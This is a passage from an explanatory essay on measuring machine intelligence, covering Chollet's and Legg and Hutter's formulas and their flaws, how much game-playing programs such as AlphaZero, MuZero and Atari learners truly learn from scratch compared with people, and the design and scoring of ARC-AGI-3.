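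If the developer instead builds the solution in, the untrained system already contains all 1,000 bits. Its priors are 1, nothing remains to be generalised and the difficulty is 0, so the score is 0 ÷ 1, or zero. The relay from the chess example would score close to zero for this reason, however often it won. Unlimited practice also results in a score of zero. If the training material covers everything in the evaluation, the simplest program that fits the material is the solution itself, so the difficulty is again 0.

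The scores have no natural maximum, because priors and experience can both be very small. A score is therefore useful only for comparison with other scores. Chollet wants the systems being compared to have similar priors and to be tested on the same scope of tasks. If humans are included, the systems' priors should be close to the ones humans are born with.

### A measure with no deduction for priors

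The best-known formal alternative deducts nothing for what a system was given. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their set-up, the agent sends actions to an environment, which returns observations and a reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can, and no environment pays out more than 1 in total. Their formula is:

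Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in one of them. K is the environment's complexity. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with 10 bits of complexity has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one with 30 bits has about 1 in a billion. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to favour agents that prefer simple explanations, as IQ tests do when the expected answer after 2, 4, 6 and 8 is 10.

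Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the highest level, gets a very low score on this measure because it can do nothing else, and chess is complex enough to have a tiny weight. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought after each observation. Nine times out of ten, this learner takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess but scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

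The measure does partly reflect learning. An agent that is slow to work out what an environment rewards may miss rewards in the meantime, so quick learners tend to score higher. It also seems hard to get a high score by building in priors, since nobody can write solutions for infinitely many environments.

That protection is weaker than it looks. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones, which a developer could prepare for. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical design that considers every computable environment consistent with what it has seen so far and picks the action with the best expected result. No computer can run AIXI, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a lookup table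 of its actions for a long enough opening period would score almost as high. The paper's version of the measure gives less weight to later rewards, so actions taken after the table runs out hardly affect the score.

This table closely resembles Block's machine. Chollet's formula would give it little or no credit on those environments, since it contained the answers from the start. Legg and Hutter would accept its high score, because they don't care whether an agent "looks intelligent on the inside". Of the two formulas, only Chollet's separates the ability to learn from the skill a system was given.

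### Quantities that nobody can compute

Both formulas depend on algorithmic complexity, which no program can compute in general. A program that outputs a string shows that the string's complexity is no greater than the program's length. To prove that no shorter program exists, someone would have to rule out every shorter candidate. Some of these may run forever, and no general method can identify which ones do.

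In *On a measure of intelligence*, a discussion of Chollet's paper, Gurevich (2024) adds that no computable function can approximate algorithmic complexity to within a fixed distance. This is a particular problem for Chollet's formula because it divides and subtracts complexities. A tester who overestimated every complexity wouldn't know whether the resulting score was too high or too low.

Legg and Hutter defend their measure by arguing that a definition serves a different purpose from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check this completely, so in practice they run many statistical tests. If they had defined randomness as passing those particular tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. With an ideal definition, researchers can keep looking for better tests. In *An Approximation of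 the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness accept that the original measure is unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

Leonid Levin devised a computable version of complexity that counts a program's running time as well as its length. Hernández-Orallo used it to build the C-Test, a set of letter puzzles with a calculated complexity for each. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The harder sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. It alternates between one series going backwards through the alphabet and another going forwards two letters at a time, so it continues with g. According to Legg and Hutter, people who took the test got plausible results, but it measures only prediction and does not require the test-taker to act. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) names incomputability as a major limitation of Legg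 and Hutter's measure and proposes using games instead.

Gurevich doubts that Chollet needs the mathematics. Chollet proves no theorems with it, and Gurevich thinks it can serve as inspiration without being taken literally. Read this way, the formula lists what a tester has to control: the tasks, the pass mark, the starting knowledge, the practice, and the distance between practice and test. The list is still useful, but it doesn't provide the exact scores that the formula seems to offer.

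### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. Theorists therefore fix a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that defines the language. Switching machines changes every complexity by at most a constant, because a program for one can run on the other with a translator in front of it. The constant matters little when the complexities are much larger, but it can be enormous.

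Gurevich shows how this affects generalisation difficulty. Suppose a task's difficulty is 1 bit divided by 100 bits, or 0.01, which means it requires almost no generalisation. Now suppose another machine requires every program to begin with a million-bit preamble, so that every complexity is a million bits greater. The same task's difficulty is then 1,000,001 ÷ 1,000,100, which is almost 1, the maximum.

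The effect on the whole score is stranger still. Priors and experience are differences between complexities, so the extra million bits cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. They don't cancel in the difficulty. Extending the invented example to the new machine gives these scores:

| System | Bits of priors and experience | Bits left to generalise | Original score | Score with a million extra bits |
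|---|---|---|---|---|
| First learner | 500 | 600 | 1.2 | 2,001 |
| Second learner | 1,200 | 600 | 0.5 | 834 |
| Built-in solution | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The system with the built-in solution, which scored zero, has overtaken a system that actually learned something.

Nobody would choose such a machine on purpose, and the obvious solution is to choose a simple one with as little built-in information as possible. Gurevich agrees that this would work in principle. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same weakness, but they expected that switching between simple machines would change the scores of highly intelligent agents very little.

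Leike and Hutter later proved that, without such a restriction, an agent's score can depend almost entirely on its first action. They describe an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward forever and the other brings none. A suitable machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight, so an agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999 and one that starts with the wrong action scores below 0.001. They can put AIXI itself near the bottom by choosing which action is rewarded. With another construction, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can.

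They consider these machines unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural one. Requiring the machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine would still leave open which standard machine to use. Their result applies to Legg and Hutter's measure and does not prove anything about Chollet's, but the table above shows that Chollet's formula also needs a good choice of machine before it can rank anything.

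### Which tasks belong in the scope?

Chollet's score is an average over tasks that somebody has chosen and weighted, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose the first learner scores 1.2 on a visual puzzle and 0.2 on a language task, while the second scores 0.5 and 1.1. The first is ahead on the puzzle alone, but the second is ahead on the average of both, by 0.8 to 0.7. (These numbers are also invented.)

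Chollet accepts this and treats intelligence as always relative to a scope. In his 2019 paper, he aims to measure a human-like form of general intelligence, so he uses human abilities as the scope and human priors as the starting point. Stating this choice openly lets others examine it. However, two testers with different scopes could both apply the definition correctly and disagree about which system is more intelligent. Legg and Hutter tried to avoid such choices by including every computable environment, but the weights they give those environments depend on the choice of reference machine.

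### Computation, time and existing knowledge

Chollet's formula penalizes learners only for the information they use. If two learners start with the same knowledge, see the same examples and reach the same skill, they get the same score, even if one takes a second and the other runs a warehouse of computers for a year. Chollet acknowledges this and says a fuller measure could also include computation, time, energy or risk. The omission matters because developers can buy more computation, just as they can buy more data.

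Researchers disagree about whether a definition of intelligence should mention resources. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time. Legg and Hutter regard such additions as "either superfluous, or wrong". They say that if limits on computation are unavoidable, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, they argue, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they used so much computation. They also imagine a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person. Few people would call the rat more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

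The rat example is an objection to counting computation, which Chollet's formula leaves out. A similar doubt applies to counting priors. Suppose a Spanish speaker learns Portuguese in a month, and someone who doesn't speak Spanish takes a year to reach the same level. Chollet's formula lowers the faster learner's score for already knowing Spanish, so the slower learner could score higher. But an employer who needs an interpreter next month would rightly choose the Spanish speaker. The formula measures how efficiently each person turned the information they had into skill, which isn't enough to decide whom to hire.

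Researchers also disagree about whether the ability to learn efficiently should be called "intelligence". Gurevich accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about Chollet's definition, Valiant replied that Chollet has a model, but asked what "real world phenomenon" it corresponds to. Valiant thinks any model of intelligence faces this challenge because the ordinary concept is so broad.

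In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six candidate definitions of intelligence, including one based on learning efficiency. Chen judges them by four standards from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a scientific definition should stay reasonably close to ordinary usage, be exact, lead to new findings and be simple. Carnap thought one such definition could be more satisfactory than another, but that it made little sense to ask whether either was correct. Chen ends up preferring a definition based on predicting the future and benefiting from the predictions.

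By Carnap's standards, Chollet's definition is fruitful, since it has led to a series of tests. It is less clearly exact. Its symbols are precise, but their values depend on which machine is used to calculate them, and nobody has agreed on one.

### From the formula to a puzzle

ARC, the puzzle test Chollet introduced in the same paper, is designed to hold most of the formula's terms steady rather than calculate the formula. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Restricting the puzzles to core knowledge is meant to equalise priors. The small number of examples limits experience, and using a different rule for each puzzle is meant to keep the generalisation difficulty high. If these controls work, the share of puzzles a system solves is evidence of how efficiently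 it learns.

Chollet lists several weaknesses in the original test. It doesn't measure the generalisation difficulty of its puzzles, and the puzzles may not be varied enough. Answers are marked right or wrong, with no partial credit. Researchers may also have an incomplete understanding of core knowledge. For anyone who wants to use the scores, the most serious weakness is that Chollet had not shown that they predict anything outside the test.

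This last gap leaves puzzle tests open to the criticism that they measure only aptitude for one kind of puzzle. A score on coloured grids directly covers only coloured-grid puzzles, though ARC Prize describes its series as the only benchmark that measures progress towards general intelligence. Such puzzles can indicate broader ability in people because, as the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed, people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but we can't assume the same of machines. Legg and Hutter warned in 2007 that a computer could earn a respectable IQ score with a collection of special-purpose programs for shapes, number sequences and analogies, yet be nearly useless at anything else. Dhar and colleagues found that ARC scores didn't reliably predict performance on several everyday language tasks, which gives the criticism some support.

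ARC's defenders can reply that those language tasks mostly test skill, which the puzzles were never meant to predict. Aguilera Briones makes a similar point about definitions of AGI, arguing that Chollet's measure, "Levels of AGI" and the psychometric approach of Hendrycks and colleagues describe three different quantities rather than estimate the same one. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that ARC measures a general ability to learn. Testers would have to show that the systems that learn most efficiently from coloured grids also learn other things most efficiently, such as an invented language or an unfamiliar game, when given the same starting knowledge and the same amount of practice.

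## When has a system learned a game from scratch?

Games make it easier to compare learners on equal terms, because a developer can state what a program received at the start and count how much it practised. Some developers say that a program learned *from scratch*, meaning without game-specific knowledge or programs supplied by others. Silver and colleagues said nearly this about AlphaZero, except that they gave it the rules of each game. Every game-playing program receives something, so the phrase is useful only with a list of the exceptions.

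The table below lists six kinds of help that a chess player can have. A *simulator* is a program that takes a position and a move and returns the next position, so a player can try out moves before choosing one. An *evaluation* is a method of scoring a position. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, AlphaZero's successor. The last three rows show typical cases.

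| Player | Rules given | Simulator given | Hand-made evaluation | Recorded games seen | Own practice games | Help at move time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Yes | Yes | Yes | For its openings | No self-play training | Search, opening book |
| Stockfish 8 (2016) | Yes | Yes | Yes | For its opening book | No self-play training, but automatic tuning | Search, opening book, endgame tables |
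| AlphaZero (2017) | Yes | Yes | No | None | 44 million | Search with the simulator |
| MuZero (2019) | Only the legal moves in the current position | Not for its search | No | None | Self-play, with the latest million games in memory | Search with a learned model |
| Language model playing from text | In its training text or instructions | No | No | Unknown number in its training text | Usually none | None |
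| Language model calling an engine | Yes | The engine's | The engine's, if it has one | Its own and the engine's | Usually none | The engine picks the move |
| Human beginner | Yes | No | A few rules of thumb | Few or none | A handful | None |

The Stockfish row would look different for a current version. The neural network that learned from an earlier Stockfish's scores arrived in version 12, as Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) explain in *Chess AI*. The Stockfish project removed the hand-made evaluation in version 16.1. Stockfish 19 learned from hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela Chess Zero network. People no longer write the evaluation, but Stockfish still didn't learn it from scratch, because another program supplied the scores. Much of that knowledge came from Leela's self-play.

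For a language model, the last column can matter a great deal. In June 2025, ChatGPT lost at chess to a 1979 program for the Atari 2600 console. In *An Atari game from 1979 “wrecked” ChatGPT in chess*, Hong quotes an IBM engineer who bet that ChatGPT would probably win if it could write code and keep notes on the game. With code, a model could build its own simulator or even a small engine without further training. Whether an engine that the model calls counts as the model's own ability is a separate dispute. The match is too old to show how well current models play.

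### How AlphaZero taught itself

AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces two things: a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. It learned to do both through a cycle of play and correction:

1. The network starts with random numbers inside it, so its first estimates are worthless.
2. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a line of play from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates highly, moves that have led to good positions, and moves that earlier simulations have seldom tried.
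3. The program picks a move at random, with better odds for moves that the simulations chose more often. It then does the same for the other side.
4. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, which counts as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the actual results and its move probabilities come closer to the choices the search made. The adjusted network plays the next games.

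The cycle works because a search that looks several moves ahead usually chooses better than the network's first guess. The network learns to make the better choice without searching, so the next search starts from a better guess. Early in training, the most reliable information comes from positions near the end of a game, where the simulations can reach a checkmate. Knowledge of what wins then spreads back to earlier positions.

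In chess, AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. The program overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish. AlphaZero also discovered the most popular human openings independently.

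AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions for itself, so its type of search depends on those learned evaluations. Maharaj and colleagues tested Leela, which volunteers had built to reproduce AlphaZero, on Plaskett's puzzle, a famous chess problem whose solution begins with an unpromising knight move. Leela examined 60 million positions without finding the win, and 92.5 per cent of them followed a single wrong move that its network preferred. Stockfish, which searches more broadly, found the forced checkmate in about 24 minutes. When the researchers gave Leela the first move, it found the checkmate after examining only 5.5 million positions, compared with about 500 million for Stockfish.

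### Why AlphaZero still needed the rules

AlphaZero needed the rules to run its simulations. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, its search used them to find the position that would follow each simulated move, list the legal moves in that position, and determine when a simulated game had ended and who had won.

The rules also shaped the network. Its input included castling rights, repeated positions and the number of moves without progress, and its output covered 4,672 possible chess moves. Silver and colleagues used the typical number of legal moves to set how much randomness went into choosing moves, and the typical length of a game to decide when to end a long one as a draw. This setup didn't include the fact that a queen is worth more than a knight, but someone had to prepare it for each new game.

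### What MuZero removed

MuZero replaced the simulator in the search with a model it learned itself. One part of its network turns the current position into an *internal state*, a set of numbers. A second part takes this state and a possible move and produces the next state. A third part estimates the likely result and the best moves from any state. MuZero therefore looks ahead by computing one internal state after another, without using the rules of the game.

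Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero to predict five moves ahead, correcting it when its predictions of the moves, the results or any points scored were wrong. Its internal state did not have to represent the board, so the network could track whatever helped it predict. The physicist Richard Feynman once claimed that someone could work out the rules of chess by watching games. MuZero did something related, but it learned only the consequences that affected its play and never had to state a rule.

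MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. When given ten seconds to search for each Go move, a hundred times longer than in training, MuZero still performed as well with its learned model as AlphaZero did with perfect rules.

The paper's summary says that MuZero mastered these games without any knowledge of the rules, but this is true only of the moves it imagined when planning ahead. A program that knew the rules ran the practice games, reported the results and gave MuZero the legal moves in the current position. MuZero's designers also used their own knowledge of chess. They gave the network the last 100 positions instead of AlphaZero's eight so that it could predict draws correctly, because chess allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move.

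Removing the simulator made the method useful in more places, because a robot or a business rarely has a perfect simulator of its surroundings. The method still needed a lot of play to learn. On Atari video games, MuZero got its best results after 20 billion frames, or screen images, of each game. At 60 frames a second, that is more than ten years of continuous play. A version that learned from less play used 200 million frames, or about 920 hours. Its median score across 57 games was 731 per cent of the human level, on a scale where random play scores zero.

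### Learning Atari games in minutes

People need far less practice to learn an Atari game than DDQN, a network that learns how many points each action is likely to bring. In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues asked people to spend at least 15 minutes on one of four Atari games they had never played, and told them only which keys they could use. The researchers compared the players' results with published scores for DDQN.

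Participants beat random play within the first minute. Within a few minutes, they passed the scores DDQN reached after 46 and 115 hours. In three of the four games, they reached the level of a professional games tester who had practised for two hours. In two games, *Frostbite* and *Venture*, they beat DDQN even after it had practised for 920 hours. The curves slightly overstate human performance because they show each person's best score so far, which cannot fall.

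Tsividis and colleagues point out a larger source of unfairness. People start with a working visual system, while DDQN has to learn to see. The researchers therefore also compared how fast people and DDQN improved from the same score, including scores at which DDQN already played fairly well.

Some of the same researchers later built EMPA, a program that started with more of what people know (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021, *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*). It receives a list of the objects on the screen, their locations and the contacts between them, and works out which set of rules best explains what has happened so far. It then brings together kinds of object that haven't yet touched, because those contacts reveal the most about the rules. Once it has a likely set of rules, it simulates the effects of its actions and plans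 how to win.

EMPA and 300 people were tested on 90 simple games. Efficiency was the share of a game's levels that a player completed, multiplied by the number of levels completed per step. A player who finishes all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000, or 0.005. EMPA was between a tenth and ten times as efficient as people on 79 of the 90 games, while DDQN was less than a hundredth as efficient as people on 67. In a game where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps. DDQN took 250,000 steps to solve two levels and never solved the others.

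EMPA learned quickly partly because its designers gave it a lot of prior knowledge. It could consider only rules written in a particular game-description language, and all 90 games had such rules, so the correct ones were always among the possibilities. It still had a lot to work out, since a game with ten kinds of object has more than 10³⁷ possible descriptions in that language. In Chollet's terms, EMPA had strong priors and needed little experience, far less than DDQN, whose priors were much weaker.

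### Two hours of practice

Atari 100k is the standard test of fast learning from weak priors. The program plays 26 Atari games and gets 100,000 actions in each, with each action lasting four frames. That is about two hours per game, the same practice time the human testers were allowed, according to The Decoder.

Researchers usually convert each score to a scale on which random play is 0 and the human tester is 1:

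normalised score = (program's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) introduced BBF, a program whose normalised score averaged above 1 but varied widely between games. In *Breakout*, BBF scored 370.6, compared with 30.5 for the human and 1.7 for random play, a normalised score of about 12.8. In *Alien*, it scored 1,173 against the human's 7,128, a normalised score of about 0.14. The average for these two games is almost 6.5, although BBF is far below human level in *Alien*. BBF beat the human score in 12 of the 26 games, while an earlier program, EfficientZero, did so in 14.

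Many researchers therefore prefer the *interquartile mean*, which averages the scores after dropping the highest and lowest quarters. The choice can reverse the conclusion. In the comparison in *NASDAQ* (2026), *DreamerV3*, a program that learns a model of each game, averages 1.25 on Atari 100k, which suggests that it learns better than a person. Its interquartile mean is only 0.54, or about half the human level.

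Programs have continued to improve. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) named EfficientZero V2, which searches ahead before every action, as the leader in July 2025. In November 2026, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) presented MeanQ-BBF, which outperformed an enlarged version of BBF at every level of score after the same two hours of practice.

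These programs come closer to starting from scratch than EMPA does, because they begin each game with an untrained network and learn from the screen and the score. However, the two-hour limit counts only the time a program spends playing. Researchers have worked on the same 26 games for years and can keep whatever network designs and settings do well on them. A program can also train on its two hours of recorded play many times, which takes more computation but doesn't count toward the limit.

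BBF also learns some games more slowly than people do. In *Amidar*, one of the four games in the human experiment, participants had made substantial progress toward the tester's level after 15 minutes. After two hours, BBF had covered only 14 per cent of the distance from random play to the human score.

### What people bring from earlier life

A person playing an Atari game for the first time has already spent years learning about objects, movement and other people's intentions. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this knowledge helps by changing a game's appearance while keeping its underlying structure the same.

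In one experiment, forty people played a small game in which a robot climbs past hazards to reach a princess. They finished in just under a minute on average, using about 3,000 actions. Another forty played the same game with new textures that hid what everything was, and they needed two minutes and 6,500 actions. A learning program took about 4 million actions for either version because it started without any knowledge of what a princess or a ladder was.

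The program needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people did in the original game and about 600 times as many in the disguised one, so recognisable pictures account for only about a factor of two. The rest of the gap could come from people's better learning or from other knowledge they could still use with the new textures.

A larger game helped to separate some of that knowledge. The player had to avoid enemies and spikes, collect a key and reach a door, and 120 people tried each version. They took these average times:

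| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Ladders that needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 |
| Empty space that looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 |
| Matching platforms and ladders made to look different from one another | 7.6 |
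| Real objects hidden among identical-looking decoys | 7.7 |
| All of the visual clues about objects hidden at once | 20 |

General expectations mattered more than particular facts. Losing the knowledge that keys open doors slowed people less than losing the ability to tell which parts of the screen were objects. When Dubey and colleagues hid all the visual clues, people moved almost at random and died an average of forty times. Many gave up, and some of those who finished had to memorise the route. Even then, the players knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left.

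Tsividis and colleagues had found no such effect in *Frostbite*. They blurred the birds and fish so that players could see that something was there but not what it was. The average first-game score was 417 with the blur and 356 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two results are compatible because Dubey and colleagues' game required knowledge of real keys and doors, whereas knowing about real birds is little help in *Frostbite*, where birds push the player around.

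People also start thinking about a new game before they make a move. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) examined how people judge unfamiliar games before playing them and how they choose their first moves. It proposes that novices run a small-scale version of the search used in strong game programs, which lets them make better-than-random judgements without any practice.

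A human beginner therefore doesn't learn a game from scratch either. Counting only the person's minutes at the console leaves out what they learned beforehand, just as counting only AlphaZero's last few games would leave out the other 44 million. The comparison can still be useful for predicting which player will master a new game sooner. To find out which one learns better from the same start, a tester would have to give the program human knowledge or take some of it away from people. Researchers have tried both, with only partial success.

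### Games with rules that arrive at the last minute

Another way to limit preparation is to keep the game secret until the test begins. This is the idea behind *general game playing*, in which a program must play any game from a description of its rules. Stanford researchers run a yearly competition that began in 2005. The rules are written in a formal language that a computer can interpret, and those of chess fit in four pages. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2015 that programs had five or ten minutes to study the rules and then one minute for each move.

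The early entrants mostly tried to maximise their own available moves and restrict their opponents'. From 2007, the leading programs played out large numbers of random games from the current position and preferred moves that tended to lead to wins. The next generation of programs spent more of the study period analysing the rules so that they could play faster afterwards. People did well against the programs in the first year's exhibition, but from then until 2015 no person beat one.

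The founder of the competition, Michael Genesereth, asked whether the intelligence in a game program lies in the program or in the programmer who wrote its recipe. If the game is secret, it is less likely to lie in the programmer, who can't write a recipe for a game they haven't seen. But the programmer can still supply general methods, such as the search through random games.

A program in the general game playing competition gets a game's complete rules, which it can use as a simulator, but almost no time to practise. MuZero can practise for as long as its developers can afford, but it gets almost no rules. AlphaZero gets both the rules and the practice, which helps explain why Silver and colleagues called general game players "comparatively weak" in 2018. *Learning to Play* nevertheless considers AlphaZero's approach less general, because people have to design its inputs and outputs for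 each game, while a general game player produces its own from the rules.

Because the competition states its rules in a formal language, it doesn't test whether a program can understand rules in plain English, as people do when they open a board game. Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* proposes a "Gardner test", named after the puzzle writer Martin Gardner, in which the player receives the rules in plain English when the game begins and must follow them without human help. Breaking a single rule means failure, even for a program that plays brilliantly and whose occasional illegal moves might barely affect its win rate.

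The article suggests starting with games such as Connect Four, Hex and Pentago, and the many variants Gardner described. These would be poor tests of learning for a language model, because people have written about them for decades. A model could recognise Hex from its first rule and use strategies from its training text. The games would still test whether the model could follow the rules. To test learning, organisers would need newly invented games, or familiar games changed so that the usual strategies fail.

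### Finishing Pokémon

The same problem affects one of the best-known demonstrations of language models playing games. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* on a public livestream in May 2025, and other models have since finished games in the series. The game takes a person tens of hours and involves exploring towns and caves, training a team of creatures and defeating a series of opponents, so a model has to pursue a goal for a very long time to finish it.

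It doesn't require the model to discover how the game works. Fans have published maps, walkthroughs and tables of each creature's weaknesses since the 1990s, and a model trained on a large part of the internet has probably seen many of them. The experiment with *Frostbite* suggests how much prior information can help. People who read the instruction manual first scored an average of 1,848 in their first game, about five times as much as those who didn't. Watching another player for less than 90 seconds raised the average to 1,144.

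Knowing a walkthrough isn't enough to finish the game, though, because a model that can recite which creature beats which may still walk into walls, forget where it has been or misread the screen. Finishing the game is therefore good evidence that the model can apply written knowledge over a long period, with help from its harness. Gemini's harness, for example, gave it information from the game's memory and a map of the areas it had explored. NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* observes that successes at well-known games often depend on game-specific aids, and that performance drops sharply without them.

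Game-playing models can do better on unfamiliar games after practising on others. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes a model that trained on a large collection of gameplay and then came close to human players, or beat them, in most of the new games it played. Its developers gave it the basic rules in advance and reported its best result from at least five runs. It did not learn those games from scratch but, as people do, applied some of what it had learned from earlier games.

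### A new game in tens of hours

The game researcher Julian Togelius and colleagues proposed a stricter standard in a 2026 paper. According to NYU's summary, a truly general player would learn any new game from scratch in about the time a skilled person takes, perhaps tens of hours, without relying on earlier exposure to the game or enormous numbers of simulated games.

This standard would exclude every program in the first table. AlphaZero and MuZero practised too much, Deep Blue and Stockfish started with too much chess knowledge, and a language model has probably seen the game before. A large game also tests whether the player can build on what it learned many hours earlier, which a short puzzle can't do.

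*AI GameStore* (2026) proposes testing this standard by comparing a program with a typical human player, after the same amount of play, on a representative sample of all the games people have made for one another. At least some people can learn and enjoy such games, which isn't true of most games a computer could generate at random. But the games also favour people, because designers build them around what human players already know. *AI GameStore* describes its own collection of games as a very small first step.

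NYU's summary, which assessed systems available earlier in 2026, describes the standard as "far beyond current capabilities". One of its reasons, that programs which learn by trial and error need far more data than a person, was already too broad. In 2021, EfficientZero averaged above the human score on Atari 100k after two hours of play per game, and the November 2026 result improved on BBF with the same amount of play. The claim about data is much more accurate for *Alien* and *Amidar* than for *Breakout*.

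The Atari results don't meet the standard, either. They cover 26 old and fairly simple games that researchers know well, while Togelius and colleagues ask for any game, including ones that take a skilled person tens of hours to learn. EMPA matched people's speed on even simpler games, using a language made for describing them. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer in one respect, because it uses games that players haven't seen before.

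NYU's other reason is that language models have no way to accumulate and refine knowledge over a long period of play. A harness that saves good notes can partly make up for this, and in the Pokémon runs it was enough to finish a long game. Those runs can't show whether it would be enough for a long game that nobody had written about.

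## How do unfamiliar games score learning?

To watch a system learn a game that nobody has written about, testers need new games that they can keep secret. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a test of this kind on 25 March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, and ARC Prize keeps 110 of them private. The score depends on *action efficiency*, or how few moves a system needs compared with people.

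### A game without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. People see the grid as a picture, while a model receives it as text. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or select a cell. The game then shows the result, sometimes as a short animation, and waits for the next move, so quick reflexes don't help.

Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. In March, ARC Prize told models only that they were playing a game, that their goal was to win, and how to submit a move. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, human testers received the same prompt. The player has to experiment to learn which keys affect which parts of the grid, then guess what counts as winning, then plan how to win.

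Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, so that players can discover the controls, and later ones require them to combine what they have learned. In tu93, a public maze-like game, the player has to find a route, deal with guards and predict the movements of patrols. A player who finishes the first level by accident will probably get stuck soon afterwards.

The designers draw only on core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They don't use letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". They keep the games' names private because a name might give away the goal, so outsiders know each game only by a four-character code. Dubey and colleagues found that recognisable objects help people play ordinary video games, and these rules remove that help.

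### Checks for novelty and luck

ARC Prize checks that its games aren't variants of each other. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the test: two games are too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if the separate solutions take 1,000 lines each but a 900-line program can solve both games, the games probably share most of their logic and would count as too similar.

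This test is a practical stand-in for algorithmic complexity because it needs only programs that people have written. It can show that two games overlap but can't rule out overlap, because a short joint program may exist that nobody has thought of. A game could also pass and still resemble a commercial game, because the test compares ARC Prize's games only with one another.

A second set of checks looks for levels that a player could win by luck. One program makes up to a million random moves in each game, and it must not beat any level after the first. Another program maps the positions that a player can reach and estimates how often random play would win. ARC Prize's limit is one win in 10,000 attempts, although it allows a higher rate on opening levels. On the first level of ls20, a public game, a random player wins once in 355 attempts.

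These checks rule out blind luck but not organised searching. In a preview competition in the summer of 2025, ARC Prize tested entries on three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58 per cent using a neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, kept a map of the positions it had seen and scored 6.71 per cent. Both explored as many moves as they could to find a winning combination. A test that recorded only wins would give this kind of search full credit whenever it succeeded, so ARC-AGI-3 also counts the moves.

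### The score for a level

The score compares the system's number of actions with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If people need 10 actions and the system takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the level score is 0.01, or 1 per cent. A system that takes 20 actions gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 10 gets 100 per cent.

Without the square, a system that needed twice as many moves as people would get half marks, which ARC Prize considers too generous. The square can also change which system ranks higher. Suppose one system finishes every level in twice the human number of moves, while another matches people on 40 per cent of the games and completes no levels in the rest. The first would score 50 per cent without the square and 25 per cent with it, while the second would score 40 per cent either way. ARC Prize has therefore decided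 that reliable but wasteful play is worth less than efficient play on fewer games, though another tester could reasonably prefer the opposite.

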